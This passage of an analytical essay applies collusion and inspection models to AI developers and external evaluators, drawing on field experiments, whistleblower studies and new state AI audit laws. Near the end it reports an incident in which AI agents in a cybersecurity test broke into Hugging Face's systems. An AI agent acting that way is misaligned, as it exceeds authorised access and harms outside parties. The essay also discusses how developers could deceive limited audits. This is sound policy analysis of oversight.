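Together, the new rules cut the share of readings that falsely showed compliance by about 80%, from 29% to roughly 5%. Auditors under these rules still shaded some readings, putting 39% of plants in the narrow band for airborne particles, where the colleges found 14%.

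Some audit firms (15 in the second year) worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked under the new rules. Better auditors volunteering for the new scheme therefore doesn't explain the result. The finding also fits poorly with a literal reading of the evolutionary models, in which an inspector is either honest or corrupt with every client. These firms changed their behaviour from one client to the next, so honesty could spread without honest firms displacing corrupt ones.

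### Which change mattered most

Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution under the new rules drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) when the bonuses started. Reports under the old rules stayed flat. Nobody randomised the timing, so something else that changed that winter could explain the jump.

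Duflo and colleagues attribute the downward drift to plants cleaning up, but auditors may also have relaxed during the first year, once they saw that a bad back-check had no stated penalty.

The evidence on back-checks comes from the end of the trial, when the colleges also began visiting plants that were under the old rules. Auditors who had recently had a back-check then reported more accurately at those plants, presumably because they now thought another visit was possible. An auditor responds to what she believes the value of a to be.

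The bonus was probably too small to make auditors honest by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the readings properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit. The bonus depended on an auditor's rank, so its value depended on what the others did:

- If everybody else invented readings, an accurate auditor would have received 52,500 instead of an average of 45,000, a gain of 7,500.
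- If everybody else was accurate, an auditor who invented readings would have dropped from an average of 45,000 to 35,000, a loss of 10,000.
- If half were accurate, the difference between the two kinds would have been 15,000, the most it could be.

Even 15,000 is well short of 26,000, so in the model's terms the bonus left aS below e. Auditors must have feared losing something else, or cared about more than money. They would have lost little by leaving the scheme, because on average the new fee exceeded the old one by only 21,000, less than the cost of the extra work. Losing their licence would have been far worse, and the regulator could already revoke it. Back-checks made that threat more credible.

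The bonus had one advantage over the bounties in the model by Bova and colleagues, which fail because an auditor who deters cheating has no cheating left to catch and so earns no bounty. In Gujarat, an auditor earned the top rate when the audit report matched the back-check, whether the plant was clean or dirty.

### Why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. But the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because almost all of the reduction came from the plants that polluted most.

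The regulator's penalties explain this. When a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases. A plant slightly over the limit therefore faced a fine F close to zero, well below its cost of complying, so an honest report gave it little reason to change.

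Part of the effect also comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction in pollution was about half as large. They consider the extreme readings genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

Around 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, although the official penalty was closure. The three-population model does not include the option of skipping the audit, which may be the best choice for a very dirty plant that can no longer buy a clean report.

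Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's gross costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but these figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the back-checkers might in time begin to collude with the auditors. That would push the parameter a back toward zero even if the official rate stayed the same.

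### Complaints in public and in private

The Gujarat trial did not involve people who lived near the plants. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports a nationwide experiment in China that tested what citizens can achieve by complaining. When a firm broke a pollution standard, the researchers decided whether citizens would complain publicly, complain privately or do nothing.

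Public appeals to the regulator on social media substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private appeals led to more modest improvements. Private appeals also tell the regulator about the violation, so the difference must come from the public being able to see the appeal. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public appeals made regulators worry less about economic growth and more about unrest over pollution. This fits the model by Hu and colleagues, in which a local government's benefit b from tolerating pollution is growth, and exposure reduces the net payoff from tolerating it.

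Additional likes and shares also made regulators 40% more likely to reply in writing and 65% more likely to investigate on site, according to Stanford SCCEI's research brief on the experiment, *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?* In the three-population model, the chance that a report succeeds, q, is fixed. If attention raised q by 65%, from 0.3 to about 0.5, the reward needed to destabilise full collusion would fall from 6.7 to about 4.

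A regulator with few staff might respond to complaints about one firm by neglecting another. To test for this, Buntaine and colleagues randomly varied the share of firms subject to complaints across prefectures (administrative areas below the province). Pollution did not rise at the other firms to offset the improvement at firms subject to complaints.

The researchers supplied the complaints, so the experiment can't show whether citizens would keep complaining of their own accord or give up once violations became rare, as the model's watchdogs do. *Social Media Engagement Increases Government Action, Decreases Pollution* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022), a column about the study, describes the wider evidence on public monitoring as mixed.

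### Colluders who learn how detection works

Colluders who know they are being watched can stop, or they can hide their collusion better. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, found signs of hiding among Japanese construction firms they suspected of rigging bids for public works. In bid-rigging, a cartel agrees on who should win a contract, and the other members submit bids designed to lose.

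The ministry that awards the contracts divides the quality of each proposal by its price, and the highest score wins. When competing firms nearly tie, chance decides which one wins, so narrow losers should ask the same price as narrow winners on average. In a rigged auction, narrow losers may ask much more. Kawai and Nakabayashi tested over 4,000 firms and picked 240 whose bids looked rigged. They grouped together firms that often bid against each other, randomly chose half of the groups, and wrote to the 107 firms in that half in February 2019. Each letter explained the test and included the firm's own results.

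The price gap between narrow losers and winners fell from 2.0% to 0.3% among firms that received the letter, and from 1.9% to 1.4% among the others. Chance alone would produce a difference this extreme about 5% of the time. A second test, which compares the scores of firms with almost equally low prices, showed no significant effect.

Winning bids stayed at around 95% of the ministry's secret maximum price, though they should have dropped if the firms had stopped colluding. Losing firms more often bid above the maximum, which disqualified them and meant they couldn't be counted as suspicious narrow losers.

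An earlier draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), contains another sign that the collusion continued. After the letters, narrow winners still had smaller backlogs of work than narrow losers, as they would if the firms were taking turns. In the draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi say a collapse of the cartels is unlikely, but they can't completely rule it out.

These firms were rivals in a cartel and had no inspector to bribe, but a firm and its inspector could respond in the same way. In the three-population model, they jointly lose 0.8 by colluding when the chance of exposure is 0.4. Halving that chance would give them a joint gain of 2, so collusion would be profitable even if concealment cost them 1. A model that treats exposure as fixed therefore overstates how much a given amount of monitoring deters collusion.

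The letters came from two academics and threatened no penalty. Kawai and Nakabayashi contrast them with two scandals, among dealers on the NASDAQ stock exchange and among banks that reported the LIBOR interest rate. In both, the suspicious behaviour stopped soon after newspapers wrote about it. Publicity may therefore matter as much for cartels as it did for Chinese regulators.

To pass the test, a cartel had to cut its winning price or have its losers bid above the maximum, and investigators already treat qualified firms that don't seriously compete as a warning sign. Kawai and Nakabayashi argue that several tests together can make collusion more expensive even if firms adapt to each one. An authority can also announce how often it checks without revealing how or when. Auditors in Gujarat knew that the colleges would re-measure a fifth of their readings, but not which ones, so their safest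 course was to take real readings everywhere.

### Thirty people who reported wrongdoing

An insider can often see what a statistical test misses. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, whose cases date from 1978 to 2020. They drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and gathered interviews and news reports on each. (They give ranges for some results because the record of a case is often incomplete.)

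| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had an apparently moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career prospects | 43–57% |
| Received death threats | 13% |
| Reported anonymously | 13% |

Half of these people first reported the problem inside their organisation, but more than 80% had gone to an outside body by their last report. Between 20% and 33% had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves. In the three-population model, most would count as colluders or colleagues of colluders, not outside watchdogs like the residents near the smokestack.

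The figures on motives are weak evidence that rewards matter little, because rewards were rarely on offer in these cases. Without a reward, the people most likely to come forward are those who would do so for moral reasons. The sample leaves out the people a reward is meant to persuade, those who stayed silent. Beri and Baker collected some information on colleagues who kept quiet, but thought it too sparse to publish. They recommend financial rewards, partly because money played a role in over a quarter of cases even though it was seldom available, and partly because of the wider economic literature.

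Selection also affects the figure for retaliation. Suppose only 20 of every 100 people who report wrongdoing suffer retaliation, but their stories are five times as likely to become well known as the others'. About 56% of the well-known cases would then involve retaliation, close to the rate Beri and Baker found. Selection could also work the other way, if the people with most to fear never reported. The 30 cases show that retaliation can be severe, but an employee can't use them to estimate how likely it is.

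Some of the other findings are less vulnerable to this bias towards famous cases. Beri and Baker point out that the move from internal to external reporting also appears in studies without it. Moral motives appear in such studies too. In a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who stood to receive a share of the money recovered, the three most common motives were integrity, justice and altruism. But people who have received a large reward have an obvious reason to mention other motives, so we can't tell from interviews how many would have come forward without it.

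### What American rewards can buy

The whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical study brought their cases under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the US government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Beri and Baker put that share at 15–25%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and similar contracts, both pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

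That total shows that the programme receives valuable tips, but not how many of them it would have received anyway. The total also leaves out any wrongdoing that firms avoided because they feared a tip. If the programme deterred most fraud, the penalties would shrink and it would look like a failure by this measure. The laboratory experiments provide better evidence that rewards cause people to report, although their stakes are tiny.

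In the three-population model, the firm's fine and the inspector's penalty total 14. Under the American percentages, a watchdog's reward would be 1.4 at the 10% rate and 4.2 at the 30% rate, which is just above the 4 at which watchdogs start to break up full collusion. Getting an inspector with a discount factor of 0.9 to turn against the firm takes a reward of 25.2, so even at the 30% rate the penalty would have to be 84.

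Limiting the reward to a share of the fine discourages staged violations, which are profitable in the model if the reward exceeds 3. A reward of 30% of the firm's fine of 8 would be 2.4, so the firm and its inspector would lose money by staging a violation.

### The missing denominator

Field studies can measure some of the quantities in these thresholds quite well. The Gujarat trial provides the cost of an honest inspection, the rate of back-checks and a count of false reports. It doesn't provide the size of the bribe, because the old audit fee covered both the visit and the favour, and nobody recorded the split. The data also don't put a monetary value on losing a licence, the penalty auditors feared most. The Chinese experiment measures how much more often regulators act when more people are watching, which gives the change in q but not its level.

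The chance that collusion comes to light is the hardest to estimate, because it requires knowing both how many deals exist and how many are exposed in the same place. The Gujarat data give the first count, at least for false readings, but don't show how many would have been exposed without the colleges' visits. Lists of whistleblowers cover some of the exposed deals but don't show how many deals exist. The 240 firms in Japan don't provide a confirmed count either, because they were only suspects.

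The duration of known cases cannot establish the yearly chance of exposure, because it does not show how many cases never came out. Beri and Baker found a median duration of three years among the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date. If all wrongdoing were eventually exposed, at a constant yearly rate, the chance of exposure would be about 21% a year. If half of all cases never came out, only a quarter would have come out within three years, and the average chance over that time would be about 9% a year. If nine out of ten never came out, it would be under 2%.

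A regulator could better estimate how often others expose false reports by secretly checking a random sample of reports and counting how many of the false ones someone else exposed. It could not act on the violations it found until the count was finished, which would be hard to defend to the people living near them.

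## Whether the payoff assumptions fit AI developers and external evaluators

The same numbers are missing for AI, but its players are easy to place in the three-population model. The developer is the firm, and it cheats if it releases or uses an AI model without the safety work that a law or its own policy requires. An external evaluator, who tests the AI model or audits the company, is the inspector. Employees, journalists and users are the watchdogs. The higher authority is harder to identify, because in 2026 developers still set many of the evaluators' terms.

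### What a developer gains by cheating

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a large developer, 3% is about 11 days of turnover. A developer that risks the fine mostly gains time, since safety work can delay a release. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* (2024), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, describes how easily a company without hard constraints can persuade itself to cut tests short to keep up with competitors.

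Outsiders don't know what a delay costs a developer, but they can estimate it roughly. Suppose a developer's turnover doubles every year, and a one-month delay postpones all of that growth by a month. Turnover over the next year is then 5.6% lower, a loss equal to about 41 days of the previous year's turnover and nearly four times the maximum fine. An eight-day delay would cost as much as the maximum fine.

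This is a high estimate, because a developer's older products can keep growing while a new one is delayed. If only a quarter of the growth depended on the new model, a month's delay would cost about 10 days of turnover, slightly less than the fine. But the fine applies only if somebody exposes the developer. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the expected fine is about one day of turnover.

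American fines are much smaller. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers, which Cooley (2026) describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation, or about 18 hours of revenue for a developer just above the threshold, and at $3 million for each later one.

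The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it, which could cost the developer more than the fine. If a developer made a fifth of its sales in Europe and all of those sales depended on the model, a six-month ban would cost it about 37 days of total turnover, more than three times the fine.

A dangerous model can also harm the company that built it, whereas a factory suffers little from its own smoke. A developer therefore often wants to know about faults, just as companies pay security testers to break into their computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, reports that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers fixed before release. A developer has little reason to pay an evaluator to overlook such a fault, but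 it may still want the evaluator to keep the finding private or to agree that the release can go ahead.

### What an evaluator gains by being lenient

Most evaluators have only the access that any user has. Those with more usually get it under confidential contracts, and according to Brundage and colleagues, developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including Apollo Research and the nonprofit METR, so they are partly describing their own position. (They would also benefit from more demand for audits.)

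The benefit b can therefore be just a better chance of keeping the contract, without anyone proposing a deal. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of 1 a year from a developer, and a critical report would raise its chance of losing the contract for good by 30 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future contracts are worth 9 today, so the evaluator gains 2.7 on average by softening the report. If it also made five times as much profit from selling the developer other services, and risked losing those too, it would gain 16.2.

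Evaluators' other business with developers is already an issue. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first and will pay for the work directly. The two companies had already announced a partnership in December 2025, and they share a business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The partnership gives Accenture more to lose by offending Anthropic, though it doesn't show that Accenture would hide anything.

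On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of the evaluator METR company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. No other evaluator has terms this generous. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, evaluators such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio need the company's approval before they publish.

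Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. An evaluator that takes no fee has no contract to lose, but it can still lose the access its researchers need to do this work. Since the scheme is voluntary, Anthropic can presumably end it. The right to publish still helps, because Anthropic can't quietly block a single awkward report. To punish METR for publishing one, it would have to withdraw access altogether, and outsiders would notice.

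An evaluator's staff may also hope for a job with the developer. California's law on AI auditors, passed in September 2026, bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the company they are auditing while they take part in the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards (both versions are in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). Without that clause, an auditor can open job talks the day after the audit ends, so a possible job remains part of b.

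### Collusion, narrow tests and honest mistakes

None of the evaluators, lawyers and journalists cited in this section describes an evaluator knowingly hiding a danger in return for a benefit. They describe conflicts of interest, which make collusion possible but don't show that it has happened. The lack of such a case in their accounts is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because the contracts are confidential and successful collusion would leave little trace.

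Evaluators can miss a danger without colluding. Brundage and colleagues describe how an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. An evaluator may test the best-behaved public model while the company uses a riskier one internally. Or it may test a model correctly a week before the developer relaxes a filter or connects the model to new tools.

Some narrow tests come closer to collusion. In what Bac and Kucuksenel call ex ante collusion, the firm pays the inspector not to look. An evaluator does something similar if it agrees to a two-week test of a single model because it hopes to be invited back, even if every number in its report is correct. Readers can judge such a test fairly only if the evaluator tells them what it didn't check. California's new law will require auditors to list what they left out and any material gaps in their access, but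 they must give this report only to the company they audited.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would tell readers how much an audit can establish.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of several versions of a model, with a few internal documents | Yes |
| 2 | Months | Partial access to the models' internals, safety documents, staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026 |
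| 3 | Several years | Full access to the models' internals, with authority to examine any concern | No |
| 4 | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and management, enough to detect active deception | No |

Audits at the first two levels can find mistakes but are unlikely to find deliberate deception by the developer. This weakens the comparison with the three-population model, where a cheating firm can't get past an honest inspector. A developer facing a level 1 audit might get past an honest evaluator by withholding a document. If deception costs the developer 1 and a bribe costs 3, it will choose deception.

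Bribery may therefore be rare now partly because developers don't need it. Deeper access would make evaluators harder to deceive, but it would also make their silence more valuable to developers. Rules on who pays evaluators will matter more as their access improves.

### What an evaluator loses, and who checks its work

In the three-population model, honesty is stable only if a lazy inspector loses more from back-checks than she saves by skipping the work. Few of the new arrangements for AI include anything like a back-check.

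In Illinois, the developer can choose and pay its auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules. The developer may not make the payment depend on the audit's results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules stop the developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a different auditor the following year.

The lead auditor must sign the report, but the Act's civil penalties apply to developers, not auditors. The state receives a redacted copy, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full one. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so investigators might obtain it later. Cooley warns companies that audit findings could become evidence in enforcement or litigation. This possibility makes an honest report more useful to the public, but it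 also raises the price a developer would pay for a softer one, as Kofman and Lawarree found with fines.

California's law does more to hold auditors accountable. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Licensed accountants answer to their own board instead. But the law provides for no routine re-inspection, so an auditor who skips the work is at risk mainly if somebody complains. California also doesn't require frontier developers to have these audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that California and New York only ask these developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

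A second California law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations", which the state will select for their expertise in assessing AI risks. An early draft, quoted in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have helped certified developers in court by presuming that they had taken reasonable care. This presumption would have encouraged developers to seek certificates, but it would also have made an undeserved certificate more valuable, so developers would have been willing to pay more for one. The summary of the final law contains no such presumption.

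At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent outside evaluation. The accord, which the table leaves out, is voluntary and creates no legal penalty for developers or evaluators.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | What a dishonest evaluator can lose | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | The developer | Future business; the Act sets no penalty for auditors | From 2028 |
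| California's register (AB 1405) | The law leaves this open | Its registration | From 2029 |
| California's verification organizations (SB 813) | The state selects a pool, and using it is voluntary | Depends on rules still to come | State must act by 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Access and reputation | Since autumn 2026 |

None of the table's mandatory rules for evaluators applies before 2028. Until then, little besides their reputations and their own motives keeps evaluators honest.

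Back-checks would be easier to organise for AI than for factories in one respect, because there are few audits. Suppose a proper audit costs an evaluator $1 million more than a careless one, and losing its accreditation would cost it $5 million. Re-checking one audit in five would be just enough to make careless work unprofitable. If five large developers are each audited once a year, that means one re-check a year.

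AI evaluations are harder to recheck because models change quickly. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges could re-measure the same chimney. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so a second evaluator who disagreed with the first might have tested a different system. To make the two results comparable, developers would have to store the exact version that the first evaluator tested.

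Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to revoke accreditation. Such a body could re-check audits and impose the penalty.

Having Accenture and METR at the same company resembles Kofman and Lawarree's two-supervisor scheme only if both examine the same questions and one gains by exposing the other's false report. The evaluators may also miss things for lack of time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they will spend most of their capacity just keeping up.

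### Who could expose a hidden danger

Employees are the people most likely to notice that an evaluator's report leaves something out. In the summer of 2025, *Call on AI Companies*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who report problems, called on companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Five of the six companies the Initiative looked at had not done so. The sixth, OpenAI, published its policy only after public pressure over agreements that restricted what staff could say about the company. The Initiative judged only whether companies published their policies, not whether the policies worked.

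One insider told the Initiative that using official channels would probably lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. Such retaliation adds to the watchdog's cost k and would be hard for a court to detect.

Some new state laws reduce part of this cost. California lets employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

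The Illinois protections cover employees who work on the risk of serious incidents and who report to public authorities or to certain people inside the company. They don't mention journalists. They also offer no reward, so in the three-population model they lower k but leave R at zero, and an employee who cared only about money would stay silent. But most of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers seem to have had moral motives.

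The California law on auditors also protects the evaluator's staff if they report misconduct, which matters because a collusive deal needs both sides to stay silent. In Abbink and Wu's experiment, rewards for reporting worked only when either partner could claim them. The California law offers protection but no reward, so its effect may be weaker.

A case from July 2026 shows how much exposure depends on the kind of danger. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI says it concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

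Nobody bribed an inspector in this case, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. The case came to light because it had a victim outside the company with a strong reason to report it. When an evaluator leaves a worrying test result out of its report, there is no such victim to expose the omission. The model uses a single value of q, the chance that a report succeeds, but for AI the chance of exposure may be close to one for an attack on another company and close to zero for an omitted test result.

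An investigator also relies on the company under investigation. According to Tom's Guide, METR proposes to investigate such incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying how the developer trained the model. The developer controls access to all of these.

### A handful of players who plan ahead

Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and only a few evaluators have deep access to them. Chance matters much more in groups that small than in the large populations that the replicator equation describes. We can calculate how much more by replacing the 50 auditors in Bova and colleagues' fixation probability with 5 evaluators.

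| Pay of a new way of working, compared with the old one | Chance of taking over among 50 | Chance of taking over among 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher (βd = 0.1) | 9.6% | 24% |
| The same | 2% | 20% |
| Lower (βd = −0.1) | 0.07% | 16% |

A worse-paid strategy hardly ever takes over among 50 evaluators, but among 5 it is two-thirds as likely to take over as a better-paid one. Paying slightly more for honesty would therefore do little to protect it when there are few evaluators, and the authority would need a much larger difference in pay.

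Developers also respond to what their rivals do, rather than simply copying whoever earned the most last year. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer commits the company to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another developer has released one first. This kind of conditional strategy can start a decline in safety standards even if no company has seen lower standards earn more.

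A strict Nash equilibrium holds for players who plan ahead as well as for those who copy whichever strategy has had the highest payoff, so the stable states of the three-population model can still last. The basins of attraction and the cycles are less reliable when players plan ahead, because they depend on gradual copying. Players with foresight can leave a bad state together if they trust each other's promises, and the White House accord is an attempt to do this. They can also keep a secret bargain going for the sake of future dealings, even when one of them would gain this year by breaking it.

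The models also treat the higher authority as fixed, while real developers try to influence it. Anthropic backed the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that can block dangerous models. A developer that already pays for expensive safety work may gain if the law makes its rivals pay too. Another may lobby for weaker rules, which could be cheaper than bribery.

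### When the standard is unclear

A smokestack has a legal limit in milligrams per cubic metre, but experts disagree about which test results show that an AI model is too dangerous. The Illinois Act has each large developer write its own safety framework, including the thresholds for a dangerous capability. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which includes following that framework. In the three-population model, the cost of complying, c, is fixed at 5, but a developer that can write a less demanding framework can lower c itself and then comply without having to hide anything from an honest auditor.

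Unclear standards also make evaluators harder to discipline. Suppose a careful evaluator fails 30% of back-checks because the second evaluator judges the same evidence differently, while a careless one fails them all. With the earlier values (a back-check rate of 0.3 and a penalty of 4), careful work reduces an evaluator's expected penalties by only 0.84. Since careful work costs 1, the honest state is no longer stable. To restore stability, the authority would have to raise the back-check rate to about 36%, compared with the original threshold of 25%.

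Raising the penalty instead would have the same effect in theory, but honest evaluators who make mistakes would face it too. Some might refuse to examine the most dangerous models, where mistakes are most likely.

Evaluators may also see too few careless audits exposed to learn from them. Suppose five evaluators each do one careless audit a year, and each audit has a 2% chance of being exposed. The first exposure would take ten years on average, and until then everybody would see that careless work is profitable. A serious accident could come sooner. The Illinois Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Brundage and colleagues note that many industries introduced strict outside checks only after a disaster. American regulators, for example, began to require approval of new medicines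 after a drug killed over 100 people in 1937.

### Which rankings of pay schemes survive

Bova and colleagues ranked vigilant pay above bounty pay because an auditor who deters all cheating earns no bounties. This argument doesn't depend on a large population or on players copying each other. If anything, foresight strengthens it, because an evaluator that plans ahead can work out that developers will behave while it is watching, and will see no reason to buy expensive tools for bounties it won't collect.

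The joint-gain condition is similarly robust. It applies whether the developer rewards the evaluator with cash, a contract or a job, as long as the reward is worth as much to the evaluator as it costs the developer. The rough figures for fines and delays suggest that a developer and its evaluator could often gain jointly from hiding a danger, at least when the danger would harm other people and not the company.

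Under vigilant pay, an evaluator loses its pay for every danger it misses. This depends on somebody later discovering the danger, which may happen late or never. An evaluator can also protect its pay by calling every AI model dangerous without running a single test. This can't happen in the model by Bova and colleagues, where auditors can report only what they have detected. Evaluators could abuse bounties in the same way. Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem by paying auditors whose readings matched the back-check, but that requires two evaluators to measure the same thing in the same way.

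Pay may also be the wrong incentive for some evaluators. A nonprofit that takes no fee from anyone it evaluates has no pay to adjust, but it can lose access. For METR, a guarantee that Anthropic can't withdraw access after a critical report would probably do more to encourage honest reporting than any bonus.

Choosing the evaluator at random looks more promising than changing the form of pay, because it works for both planners and copiers and doesn't require agreement on what is dangerous. In the earlier example, an evaluator gained 2.7 in future contracts by softening its report. If an authority assigned evaluators at random, that gain would disappear, even with only three evaluators to choose from, because a soft report would win no extra contracts. The evaluator that also sold the developer other services would still gain 13.5, so the authority would have to restrict those services too.
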